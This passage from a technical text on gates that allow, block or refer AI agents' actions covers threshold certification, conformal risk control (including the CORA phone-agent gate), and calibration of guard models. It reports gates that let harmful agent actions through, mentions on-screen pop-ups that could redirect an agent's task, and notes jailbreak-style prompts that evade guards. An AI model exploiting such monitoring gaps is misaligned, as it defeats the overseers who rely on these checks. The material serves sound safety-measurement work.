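These numbers hold for a threshold chosen before looking at the calibration set. Choosing among many thresholds on that set requires a correction, because one may look good by chance.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) proposed a method in which the user sets a risk level and the classifier rejects enough cases to meet it. The algorithm sorts the calibration cases by score and tries the middle score as a threshold. It then computes an upper bound on the error rate among cases scoring above that threshold. If the bound is below the risk level, it tries a looser threshold, and otherwise a stricter one. Each try halves the remaining range, so 1,000 calibration cases take about ten tries.

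The algorithm divides the permitted chance of failure equally among the repeated tries. With ten tries and 95% confidence overall, each bound must hold with 99.5% confidence. Certifying a 1% error rate then takes 528 cases without an error instead of 299. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv guaranteed a 2% error rate with 99.9% probability while deciding almost 60% of the test images. They counted an error when the right label was not among the classifier's five best guesses.

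The Learn-then-Test framework offers a way to try several thresholds without dividing the chance of failure. In its fixed-sequence version, the developer lists the thresholds before seeing the calibration data, usually from strict to loose. Each threshold gets a test at the full 95% confidence. The procedure stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. Suppose the target is at most 5% harmful actions among those allowed:

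| Allow from | Allowed | Harmful | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 2 | 3.1% | Pass |
| 0.98 | 300 | 5 | 3.5% | Pass |
| 0.95 | 400 | 12 | 4.8% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 450 | 20 | 6.4% | Fail, stop |

The gate can allow actions scoring 0.95 or higher. If the developer had divided the 5% chance of failure among the four tests, the bound at 0.95 would have been 5.5%, and the gate could have allowed only actions scoring 0.98 or higher.

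The fixed sequence works because the procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many thresholds follow. But a poorly chosen first threshold can stop the procedure before it certifies anything. If the list began at 0.999, with 40 allowed actions and none harmful, the bound would be 7.2%, too high to pass the test.

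READY used a simpler safeguard. It chose each threshold on 375 cases, then tested it once, unchanged, on the other 375. GLM-5.2 reached an estimated 76.2% against a target of 76%, but it failed because its lower bound was 72.5%. Across the whole range of targets, only 46% of the policies passed when READY aimed for exactly the target on the first 375 cases. Aiming five percentage points higher raised this to 95% but required more human review.

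### Conformal sets and the rule for asking

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels and guarantees its *set coverage*, the probability that the set contains the true label. For each calibration case, the developer computes 1 minus the probability the classifier gave to the true label. With *n* cases and a permitted miss rate α, the cut-off is the *k*-th smallest of these numbers, where *k* is (*n* + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The set for a new case contains every label for which 1 minus the classifier's probability is no larger than the cut-off.

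With 99 calibration cases and α = 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest number. If that is 0.7, the set includes "acceptable" when *p* is at least 0.3 and "harmful" when *p* is at most 0.7. An action with *p* = 0.9 gets the set {acceptable}, and one with *p* = 0.5 gets both labels.

In KnowNo, a 2023 system for robots that plan with a language model, the robot acts if such a set contains one option and asks a person if it contains several. Applied to the example, this rule allows above 0.7, blocks below 0.3 and asks in between.

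*Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions* (Li, 2026) applies the same rule to security alerts, where the labels are attack techniques. A wrong automatic decision can occur only if the true label is missing from the set, so its probability is at most α. Unlike the thresholds derived from costs, a single cut-off gives no extra weight to false allows.

### CORA: conformal risk control for phone agents

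Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction from missed labels to any bounded loss that can only grow as the threshold loosens. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a gate for agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping.

In CORA, a model called the Guardian gives each proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1, and the action is executed if the score is at or below a threshold. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, decides whether to abort, ask the user to confirm, or have the agent reconsider. Both models receive the user's original goal in a separate field and treat all on-screen text as untrusted, so that a pop-up cannot change the task.

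The loss is 1 if an action is harmful and CORA executes it, and 0 otherwise. The developer picks the largest threshold that satisfies

(harmful actions executed in the calibration set + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next action is harmful. With 999 calibration cases and a budget of 1%, the threshold may let through at most nine harmful actions. This guarantee is weaker than that of a certified threshold because it holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so one unlucky set can produce a threshold that lets through more harmful actions than the budget allows.

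Feng and colleagues compared the chosen threshold with fixed thresholds on 1,075 held-out actions, with a budget of 5%. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Threshold on the risk score | Executed | Harmful and executed | Harmful share of executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 922 | 6 | 0.7% |
| 0.90 | 957 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 0.952, chosen by the method | 967 | 26 | 2.7% |

The result is well within the budget. But moving from 0.90 to 0.952 added ten executed actions, six of them harmful. Under the losses assigned earlier, allowing those ten would give a total loss of 300, compared with 10 for asking about them. Conformal risk control selects the loosest threshold within the budget, regardless of whether the last few actions are worth the risk.

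The guarantee also covers only the Guardian's threshold. When Feng and colleagues tested the Diagnostician at the same threshold, the share of actions executed rose to 93.30%, and 5.67% of all actions were both harmful and executed, exceeding the budget. The extra harm presumably came from actions that the Diagnostician released. Replacing the Diagnostician with simple rules raised the share of all actions that were both harmful and executed to 8.84%.

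When the user's goal was not kept separate, harmful executed actions rose from 1.30% to 5.58% at a fixed threshold of 0.7, and the method had to lower its own threshold from 0.952 to 0.378 to stay within the budget.

The researchers also built Phone-Harm, a benchmark of 150 harmful and 150 harmless tasks. On the harmful tasks, CORA executed 79.80% of the steps, and harmful executed steps made up 4.37% of all steps and 5.34% of executed ones. AutoGLM, a phone agent without the gate, executed 44.44% of the steps, and its harmful executed steps made up 3.58% of all steps and 6.42% of executed ones. CORA let the agent do much more at a slightly lower risk per executed step, but with more harm in total. On the harmless tasks, it referred only 0.42% of steps to the Diagnostician.

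### "Wrong and decided" is not "wrong given decided"

CORA's budget limits the share of proposed actions that are both harmful and executed. The proof doesn't limit the share of executed actions that are harmful, although Feng and colleagues describe a 1% budget as meaning that at most 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, on average. The two rates were close in their test, at 2.4% of proposed actions and 2.7% of executed actions, because CORA executed nine in ten of the actions proposed.

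The difference grows as a gate asks more. Li writes the relation as

share wrong and decided = share decided × error rate among decided cases

The joint rate is the share of all cases that a gate decides and gets wrong. A gate that decides 10% of cases and gets half of those wrong therefore has a joint rate of only 5%, and a gate that decides none has a joint rate of zero. Li observed the latter when one training run of a baseline classifier met its error limit by referring every alert to a person. This did not recur on retraining, but any gate can meet a limit on the joint rate this way.

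Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, draw the same distinction for a system that checks whether an agent's tool still behaves as it did when the developers approved it. In one experiment, they replaced each approved tool with an impostor. The system accepted an impostor in only 0.6% of checks, but its error rate among acceptances was 100% because every tool it could accept was an impostor.

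Li's remedy is to require a minimum share of automatic decisions as well as a maximum joint rate, which is the share of all cases that are both decided and wrong. If the joint rate is at most 5% and the gate decides at least half of all cases, the error rate among decided cases is at most 10%. A developer who wants a tighter limit can certify the error rate among allowed actions directly with the Clopper–Pearson bound.

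### Failures hidden in an average

A gate can meet a limit on errors among decided cases and still have a much higher error rate among the actions it allows. Suppose it decides 1,000 actions, blocking 800 and allowing 200. If it makes 20 errors, its selective risk (the error rate among decided cases) is 2%. If all 20 are false allows, 10% of the actions it allowed are harmful.

Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *SAGE-CP*, derive how low the coverage of conformal sets can fall within a group. If the overall miss rate is at most α and the group makes up a share π of the cases, its set coverage can fall to 1 − α/π. With α = 10%, set coverage can be as low as 60% for a group that makes up a quarter of the cases, and zero for one that makes up a tenth.

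Their experiments with image classifiers show that the gap also occurs in practice. The classifiers decide easy images with one model and pass harder ones to several. Across ten data sets, set coverage matched its target of 0.900 overall but averaged 0.623 on whichever route did worse. Computing a separate cut-off for each route raised that average to 0.887 but increased the average set size from 1.9 to 2.2 labels, which for a gate would mean more questions.

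A gate's developers can likewise calibrate separately for file operations, messages and payments, but each group then needs enough cases of its own. If a calibration set of 299 allowed actions contains only five payments, the developers can certify very little about payments.

### The assumption behind the guarantees

Certified thresholds, conformal sets and conformal risk control all assume that the calibration and deployment cases come from the same distribution. In the conformal methods, this assumption takes the form of *exchangeability*, meaning that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Phone-Harm does not meet this condition, because people wrote its tasks independently of CORA's calibration data. The harm rates measured on Phone-Harm therefore come with no guarantee.

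The binomial calculations also require independent cases. Actions within a session tend to resemble each other, so three hundred actions from ten sessions provide less information than three hundred from separate sessions. Feng and colleagues therefore keep all the steps of an episode in the same data set, and Chatrath and colleagues count repeated runs of one audit as a single case.

Suppose a developer finds no harmful actions among 299 allowed ones and certifies that fewer than 1% of allowed actions are harmful. The company then connects the agent to a payment service. If payments become a tenth of the allowed actions and one in five of them is harmful, at least 2% of allowed actions are now harmful. The gate's threshold and calibration record don't change, so the developer can't detect the increase from either.

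## Calibration and its measurement on each distribution

The cost formulas give the right decisions only if *p* matches the observed frequencies near the two thresholds. Developers can check this on labelled cases, but the result holds only for the distribution those cases came from.

### Exact definitions

Let *Y* be 1 if a proposed action is acceptable and 0 if it is harmful. A gate is calibrated on a distribution if, for every value *v* that it outputs,

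P(*Y* = 1 | *p* = *v*) = *v*

A gate is calibrated when a share *v* of the actions with *p* = *v* is acceptable. The same gate can be calibrated on one company's actions and badly miscalibrated on another's.

For more than two labels, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define calibration through the top label, whose probability is the classifier's confidence. The classifier is calibrated if

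P(chosen label is right | confidence = *v*) = *v*

Top-label calibration ignores the labels the classifier did not choose. Suppose a gate assigns allow, ask and block probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 to a group of messages, and the right labels turn out to be 80% allow, 5% ask and 15% block. The top label is calibrated, but messages that the gate should block are three times as common as it predicts. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) therefore also defines a marginal calibration error, which compares probability and frequency for each label separately.

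Top-label calibration can mislead even with two labels, because it treats *p* = 0.9 and *p* = 0.1 as the same confidence. Suppose 80% of 500 actions with *p* = 0.9 are acceptable, and none of another 500 with *p* = 0.1 are. The top label is right for 400 actions in the first group and all 500 in the second, so its overall accuracy is 90%, which matches the confidence. Yet *p* is 0.1 too high in both groups, and in the first group that error could lead the gate to allow unacceptable actions. A gate's developers should therefore measure calibration on *p* itself.

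### The expected calibration error

A gate may never output exactly the same *p* twice, so nobody can compute the frequency for each value from a finite sample. The usual solution is to sort the cases into bins. For each bin *m*, with *n*ₘ of the *n* cases, the developer compares the average *p* with the observed share of acceptable actions:

ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |observed shareₘ − average *p*ₘ|

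The next table applies this to 1,000 actions, with the earlier thresholds of 0.20 and 0.98 as the edges of the bins.

| Range of *p* | Decision | Actions | Average *p* | Acceptable | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.20 | Block | 200 | 0.05 | 16 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 0.20 to 0.98 | Ask | 300 | 0.70 | 180 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.98 to 1 | Allow | 500 | 0.99 | 480 | 0.96 | 0.03 |

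The ECE is 0.2 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.051. *Beyond ECE* (2026) gives an equivalent form that is easier to calculate by hand, which adds up the absolute differences between expected and actual counts and divides by the number of cases. The gate's outputs imply 10, 210 and 495 acceptable actions, and the actual counts are 16, 180 and 480. The differences are 6, 30 and 15, which add up to 51, and dividing by 1,000 cases gives 0.051.

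A reliability diagram plots each bin's observed share against its average *p*, so a calibrated gate's points lie on the diagonal. Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram doesn't show how many cases each bin holds. They also describe the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between the observed share and the average *p* in any bin, and is 0.10 here.

### What the ECE misses

More than half of the ECE in the table comes from the middle bin, where the gate asks anyway. Correcting only that bin would lower the ECE from 0.051 to 0.021, probably without changing any decisions. The error in the top bin leads to worse decisions. The gate's outputs imply that 1% of the allowed actions are harmful, but 4% are. With a loss of 50 for a false allow, the average loss is 2 per allowed action, compared with 1 for asking. The bottom bin has the same gap of 0.03, but it does no harm because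 blocking still has the lowest expected loss at 8%.

A gate that gives every action the same *p* can also have an ECE of 0, as in the earlier example of a constant 0.90. If 99% of the actions are acceptable and the constant is 0.99, the gate lets every harmful action through. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) notes that uniformly high confidence gives a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. This problem especially affects gates because most of the actions agents take are harmless.

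The result depends on the bins as well. Suppose one bin contains 100 actions with *p* = 0.92, of which 99 are acceptable, and 100 with *p* = 0.98, of which 91 are. The average *p* and the observed share are both 0.95, so the gap is 0. With a bin for each value, the gap is 0.07 in both. Kumar and colleagues prove that binning can only hide calibration error in this way, never add to it, if there is unlimited data. For an image classifier on ImageNet, 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02, and finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high. (They used the root of the average squared gap, but found the same pattern with the ECE.)

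Language models that write out their confidence use few distinct values, which makes their ECE sensitive to where the bin edges fall. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), GPT-5.2 mostly gave confidences such as 90, 95 and 100 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Its ECE differed by up to about 13% (relative) between 10 and 20 bins, because moving a bin's edge slightly put many answers in a different bin.

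Finer bins hide less miscalibration, but each contains fewer cases and so more chance variation. Suppose a gate is perfectly calibrated and a bin contains 100 actions with *p* = 0.90. The observed share will typically miss 0.90 by about 0.024 by chance, and the ECE counts every miss as error, whether it is above or below. With 10,000 actions in the bin, the typical miss is 0.0024. Small test sets therefore make well-calibrated gates look worse than they are. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that this kind of bias disappears only if the number of bins stays small relative to the number of cases.

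Researchers commonly use fifteen bins of equal width. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead uses bins with equal numbers of cases and sets the number of bins from the sample size, which gives 11 bins for 1,000 cases. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) adds bins as long as observed accuracy rises from each bin to the next. None of these choices is right for every data set, so an ECE reported without its bins is hard to compare with another.

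### Measures that catch what the ECE misses

The Brier score is the average squared difference between *p* and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*p*ᵢ − *Y*ᵢ)²

Log loss uses the logarithm of the probability that the gate gave to the label that turned out to be right:

log loss = −(1/*n*) Σᵢ [*Y*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ + (1 − *Y*ᵢ) ln(1 − *p*ᵢ)]

Lower is better for both, and neither needs bins. They also penalize a gate that always outputs the base rate. Suppose 900 of 1,000 actions are acceptable. Gate A outputs 0.90 for all of them. Gate B outputs 0.98 for 900 actions, of which 882 are acceptable, and 0.18 for the other 100, of which 18 are acceptable. Both gates have an ECE of 0.

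| Gate | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, always 0.90 | 0 | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| B, 0.98 or 0.18 | 0 | 0.032 | 0.14 |

Kumar and colleagues explain that the Brier score is the sum of the squared calibration error and a term for *sharpness*, which reflects how well the outputs separate the two labels. Both gates here have zero calibration error, so their scores differ only in sharpness. Because the score combines both terms, a poor Brier score doesn't show whether the probabilities are wrong or the cases are hard to tell apart.

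Log loss penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. A harmful action with *p* = 0.9 adds 2.3 to the log loss sum and 0.81 to the Brier sum. At *p* = 0.999, it adds 6.9 and almost 1. A single harmful action with *p* = 1 makes the log loss infinite. But both measures penalise an error on a harmful action exactly as much as an equally confident error on an acceptable one.

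The most informative check for the decision itself is the calibration gap near the allow threshold. The developer takes the actions with *p* in a narrow range, for example between 0.97 and 0.99, and counts how many are harmful, which should be about 2%. If 5 of 100 are harmful, the 95% interval for the true rate is 1.6% to 11.3%, so the gate may still be calibrated there. If 10 of 200 are harmful, the interval is 2.4% to 9.0%, which excludes 2%. Few test sets have 200 labelled actions in such a narrow range unless the developers collect them on purpose.

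*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure of confident mistakes, the share of all test cases that a guard model classifies wrongly with over 90% confidence. A gate's developers can split these mistakes into harmful actions with *p* above 0.90 and acceptable actions with *p* below 0.10, because only the first kind leads to false allows.

### Strong classifiers with poor probabilities

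Guard models are language models that label a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe. They judge text rather than actions, but they are the models most similar to gates among those whose calibration researchers have measured on many data sets. Lek and colleagues compared 13 guard models, including their own, LLaDA-Guard. An ordinary guard reads the text and predicts the word "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard instead hides parts of the text, measures how well it can reconstruct them under each label, and uses the difference to calculate the probability of each label.

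The table shows six of the guards. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, measures how well a guard ranks unsafe texts above safe ones. F1, computed at a threshold of 0.5, combines the share of flagged texts that are unsafe with the share of unsafe texts that the guard flags. Both are averages over six data sets. The other columns add a seventh, PHTest, which consists of harmless prompts that look alarming.

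| Guard | AUPRC | F1 | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1% | 82.8% | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.48 |
| WildGuard 7B | 92.7% | 84.8% | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 92.7% | 84.9% | 0.088 | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 90.6% | 83.2% | 0.126 | 0.104 | 0.50 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 87.3% | 78.1% | 0.095 | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 84.1% | 75.8% | 0.127 | 0.127 | 1.69 |

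Qwen3Guard ranks texts best but has the highest ECE of the six, while Llama Guard 3 ranks them much worse and has the second-lowest ECE. Llama Guard 4 and NemoGuard have almost the same ECE, but Llama Guard 4's log loss is more than three times NemoGuard's, which suggests that it makes some very confident mistakes.

Average ECE can also hide poor calibration on individual datasets. WildGuard's ECE was 0.021 on one set of responses and 0.238 on PHTest. LLaDA-Guard has the lowest average, but its ECE on OpenAI's moderation data was 0.160, more than twice Llama Guard 3's 0.071. Lek and colleagues also ran a version of LLaDA-Guard that predicts the label directly, and found that reconstruction improved AUPRC and F1. They don't give the ECE for the direct version, so LLaDA-Guard's lower average ECE may come partly from the underlying model or its training data.

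An earlier comparison, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024), tested nine guards on twelve data sets and found the same split between accuracy and calibration. The lowest average ECE was 14.4% for prompts and 11.4% for responses, and several guards gave most of their answers a confidence above 90%. On prompts rewritten to get past safety measures, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. That F1 means it was wrong in at most about 13% of cases, so if both figures describe the same predictions, most of the calibration error must come from right answers with too little confidence rather than from overconfidence.

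The two comparisons also report different ECEs for WildGuard on OpenAI's moderation set, 33.8% in the earlier paper and 20.6% in the later one. Differences in the bins, the prompts or how the probability was extracted could each explain the gap, which is larger than most of the differences between guards in the table.

Guo and colleagues offer a reason why accurate classifiers become overconfident. Once a network labels almost all its training cases correctly, further training can still reduce log loss on those cases by raising the network's confidence. In one of their image classifiers, test error fell from 29% to 27% while log loss on test cases got worse.

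### One gate, two sources

Suppose a gate checks 500 actions from a coding agent and 500 from an email agent, and outputs *p* = 0.90 for all of them. The share of acceptable actions is 98% for the coding agent and 82% for the email agent.

| Source | Actions | Average *p* | Observed share | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 500 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| Email | 500 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Both together | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

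The pooled ECE is 0 because the two errors cancel. If the same bins are used throughout, the pooled ECE can't exceed the weighted average of the separate ECEs, so pooling can make a gate look better calibrated but never worse.

The errors can lead to wrong decisions. If a false allow has a loss of 8 and a question has a loss of 1, the allow threshold is 0.875 and the gate allows everything. The average loss on the pooled data is then 0.80, which is lower than the loss from asking. But the average loss from allowing email actions is 8 × 0.18 = 1.44, so the gate should have asked about them.

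The cancellation also depends on the mix of sources. If email grows to 80% of the actions and nothing else changes, 85.2% of all actions are acceptable and the pooled ECE rises to 0.048. A gate that is calibrated on each source stays calibrated for any mix of the two. The section on covariate shift covers changes in the inputs within a source.

### Calibration across domains

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, turn this into a requirement. A classifier is calibrated across several domains if, in every domain *e* and for every output *v*,

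P(*Y* = 1 | *p* = *v*, domain = *e*) = *v*

They use the example of a classifier that gives patients a 0.9 probability of being ill, when 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another. The difference suggests that the classifier relies on a *spurious* feature, one whose connection with the label changes from place to place, such as the marks technicians leave on X-rays. For a gate, the word "test" in a file path could be such a feature, because it marks disposable data in a software company and patients' results in a laboratory.

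A classifier that is calibrated on every training domain is also calibrated on any mixture of them. Wald and colleagues prove a stronger result for linear classifiers when the features follow a normal distribution for each label. If there are more than twice as many training domains as spurious features, a classifier that is calibrated on all of the domains gives the spurious features no weight, apart from rare coincidences in the data, and so stays calibrated on new domains of the same type. The proof assumes unlimited data, and Wald and colleagues treat it as motivation rather than a full justification for using the method in practice. It also assumes that the domain doesn't change the label directly, which is false when one company forbids what another allows.

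Each domain needs its own labels. The theory does not give the number needed for finite samples, but a binomial calculation gives a rough estimate. With 100 labelled actions in a bin near 0.90, the observed share is accurate to within about six percentage points. Ten such bins in each of five domains require 5,000 labels.

*Multicalibration* extends the requirement to overlapping groups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, developed it to protect people from predictors that are fair to their group only on average. For example, a lender could predict the group's average repayment rate for every member. The predictions would be perfectly calibrated for the group but too low for its most reliable members. A predictor is α-multicalibrated for a collection of groups if, among the members of each group who receive the same prediction,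 the average true probability is within α of that prediction, with an allowance for rare predictions.

For a gate, the collection of groups could include payments, actions with a new recipient, actions late in a session, and every combination of these. The algorithm looks for a group and an output value where the predictions are too high or too low, shifts those predictions, and repeats until it finds no gap above the limit. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that the resulting predictor is at least as accurate as the original, measured by squared distance from the true probabilities.

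The guarantee covers only groups that the developers can describe in advance using the gate's inputs, and only on the distribution of the labelled data. It doesn't extend to a new company in the way that Wald and colleagues hope for. On the other hand, a label can count for many groups at once. The researchers' first upper bound on the number of labels grows with

log(number of groups) / (α⁶γ⁶)

where γ is the smallest group's share of the cases. Going from 100 groups to 10,000 only doubles the bound, but halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by 64. With α and γ both at 0.1, the expression for 100 groups is over four trillion. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues improve on this bound, and its use is in showing what makes the task expensive rather than in planning a data set.

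### How to correct the probabilities

Recalibration adds a function that converts the classifier's outputs into better-calibrated probabilities without changing the classifier. The developers fit this function on the calibration set. Three methods are common, and the first two work on the logit, which for two classes is *z* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

*Temperature scaling* has one parameter, *T*. The developers

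1. compute the logit of every case in the calibration set,
2. divide all the logits by a trial value of *T* and turn them back into probabilities,
3. choose the *T* with the lowest log loss on the calibration labels, and
4. use that *T* for every new case.

Setting *T* = 2 halves the logit of *p* = 0.99 from 4.60 to 2.30, which gives a corrected probability of 0.91. A *p* of 0.01 becomes 0.09, and a *p* of 0.50 is unchanged. Temperature scaling can therefore correct a gate that is too confident in both directions, but not one that is too optimistic about everything.

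*Platt scaling* adds a second parameter, *b*. The corrected probability is 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*az* + *b*)), and the developers choose *a* and *b* together to minimize the same log loss. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −1, the 0.99 becomes 0.79 and the 0.50 becomes 0.27. Setting *b* to 0 gives temperature scaling.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that the probability never falls as the output rises. The developers sort the calibration cases by *p* and start with each label, 0 or 1, as its own group. They merge any group whose average is lower than the previous group's with that group, and repeat until the averages never fall. Suppose five actions with *p* of 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 have the labels 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The third label is lower than the second, so the developers merge those two cases into a group with an average of 0.5. The corrected probabilities are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. With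 so few cases, the method gives probabilities of exactly 0 and 1 and removes the difference between 0.70 and 0.80. It needs far more labels than the other two methods, but can correct errors of almost any shape.

Kumar and colleagues point out that temperature and Platt scaling produce continuous outputs, so binning can only give a lower bound on the remaining calibration error. Their own method fits a scaling function, sorts its outputs into bins with equal numbers of cases, and replaces each output with its bin's average. The gate then has a limited set of possible outputs, and developers can check each one against labels.

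All of this assumes that the calibration cases come from the distribution the gate will run on. Liu, Huang and colleagues tested what happens when they don't, by fitting each guard's temperature on XSTest, a small set of prompts, and applying it to every test set. For the first Llama Guard, the ECE on XSTest fell from 20.5% to 9.4%, but the average over all seven prompt sets fell only from 28.5% to 26.3%. For MD-Judge, a guard for responses, the average rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

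No function of *p* alone can repair the example with two sources, because every action has the same output of 0.90 and so gets the same corrected value. The developers need a separate correction for each source, or a gate that takes the source into account. Wald and colleagues propose robust isotonic regression as a compromise for domains where separate corrections aren't possible. It chooses the function that minimizes the largest squared error in any domain. In the example it would output 0.82 for every action, which is exactly right for email and off by 0.16 for coding, because email outcomes are harder to predict and email therefore has the largest error.

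Robust isotonic regression improved accuracy more than ordinary isotonic regression on pooled data in one of two tests. On satellite images, accuracy in the worst unseen region was 32.6% without correction, 33.1% with the ordinary version and 37.2% with the robust one. On tumour images from an unseen hospital, both versions raised accuracy from 66.7% to 71.2%. Retraining the network's top layers with a penalty for calibration error in each domain raised accuracy further, to 44.2% on the satellite images and 75.8% on the tumour images. These gains in accuracy don't establish that the probabilities were calibrated in the unseen regions or hospital.

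### What to report for a gate

A report on a gate needs one row for each distribution the gate will run on, with the number of labelled cases and the bins used for the ECE. Kumar and colleagues use the *bootstrap* to get an interval for the calibration error. They draw 1,000 new samples from the test cases, with repeats allowed, compute the calibration error of each sample, and take the range that contains the middle 90% of the results. If the actions come in sessions, the developers should draw whole sessions. The table gives invented results for two sources with 1,000 labelled actions each.

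| Distribution | ECE (90% interval) | Allowed | Blocked | Asked | Harmful among allowed | Acceptable among blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.02 (0.01–0.03) | 80% | 5% | 15% | 4 of 800 (0.5%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |
| Email | 0.07 (0.05–0.09) | 60% | 8% | 32% | 24 of 600 (4.0%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Both together | 0.03 (0.02–0.04) | 70% | 6.5% | 23.5% | 28 of 1,400 (2.0%) | 13 of 130 (10%) |

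An operator who accepts at most 2% harmful actions among those allowed would approve this gate based on the pooled row, even though 4% of the email actions it allows are harmful. The operator can use the counts to calculate an upper bound for each rate, which at 95% confidence is about 1.1% for coding and 5.6% for email.

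## Calibration of the cases a classifier accepts

In the last example, the gate's probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies for coding actions (an ECE of 0.02) than for email actions (0.07). An operator could let the gate decide the coding actions and have a person decide every email action. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) generalises this idea by training a second model, the *selector*, to recognise and reject cases where the classifier's probability is unreliable. An ordinary selective classifier instead rejects cases whose probability is near one half, even if that probability is accurate.

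### Uncertain labels and unreliable probabilities

Fisch and colleagues give the example of a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. A classifier that predicts "no cancer" will probably be right, but a 30% risk could change the patient's care, so the doctor also needs an accurate estimate of that risk.

A gate's probability can also be accurate when the label is uncertain, as with the earlier request to clean up old branches, where a *p* of 0.5 was exactly right. But when an agent calls a service that was missing from the gate's training data, the gate may output 0.95, which makes the label look almost certain, even though only 75% of such calls are acceptable.

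### Selective calibration and its error

A classifier and its selector are *selectively calibrated* if, for every value *v* that the classifier outputs on accepted cases,

P(*Y* = 1 | *p* = *v*, accepted) = *v*

This is the earlier definition of calibration, restricted to accepted cases. The *selective calibration error* measures how far the accepted cases are from meeting it:

selective calibration error = (E[ |P(*Y* = 1 | *p*, accepted) − *p*|^*q* | accepted ])^(1/*q*)

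With *q* = 1, this is the average gap between probability and frequency, and the ECE of the accepted cases estimates it. With *q* = 2, it is the square root of the average squared gap, so large gaps count for more. As *q* grows without limit, it approaches the largest gap. With more than two labels, Fisch and colleagues use the top-label version of calibration.

A selector that rejects nearly everything could have a very low calibration error, so the developers also set a minimum share of cases to accept. Fisch and colleagues prove that for any classifier and any minimum share, some selector meets the minimum without raising the calibration error. This selector accepts the outputs with the smallest gaps first. In the earlier table of 1,000 actions, the gap was 0.10 for the 300 actions that led to a question and 0.03 for both the 200 blocked actions and the 500 allowed ones. Rejecting the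 300 that led to a question lowers the error from 0.051 to 0.03.

That selector would be useless for the gate, which asks about those 300 actions anyway. The proof also assumes the developers know the true frequencies. No selector can bring the error to zero if every output is too high by the same amount.

### A feature that marks the reliable cases

Fisch and colleagues construct an example in which selection removes all calibration error. Each input has two features. The classifier outputs the first, a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, as its probability and ignores the second, which is binary. If the binary feature is 1, the output is the true probability. If it is 0, the true probability is higher by a fixed amount Δ, capped at 1. A selector that accepts only inputs with a binary feature of 1 therefore has a selective calibration error of 0.

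Suppose the binary feature is 1 if the gate's training data included the service that the agent is using, and 0 otherwise. Overestimates are more dangerous for a gate than underestimates, so suppose the true probability equals *p* for familiar services and is 0.2 lower than *p* for new ones (or 0 if *p* is below 0.2). Familiar services account for 70% of actions and new ones for 30%, with the same distribution of *p* in both. The calibration error over all actions is about 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, or slightly less because probabilities can't fall below 0. If the selector accepts only actions on familiar services, it accepts 70% of actions and the calibration error is 0.

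Two of these actions show how this selector differs from one based on confidence:

| Action | Service | *p* | True chance of being acceptable | Selection by confidence | Selection by calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a shared document | Familiar | 0.60 | 0.60 | Reject | Accept |
| Update a customer record | New | 0.95 | 0.75 | Accept | Reject |

A threshold on *p* can't reproduce the last column because both kinds of service produce every value of *p*. The selector needs information that *p* doesn't contain. In practice, no single feature identifies the unreliable cases this cleanly, so the selector has to learn a pattern from several imperfect features.

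### Training the selector

Fisch and colleagues leave the classifier unchanged, so their method also works for a model that the developers can't retrain. The training has six steps:

1. Run the classifier on labelled data that it was not trained on, and record its probabilities.
2. Compute the selector's inputs for each case. These are the top probability, the predicted class, the probabilities of all classes, and four scores for how unusual the case is compared with the training data. One of the four, for example, is the average distance to the nearest training cases.
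3. Simulate possible shifts by altering whole sets of cases. Each round uses 32 sets of 1,024 cases, with a different alteration for each set.
4. Find the four sets with the highest selective calibration error.
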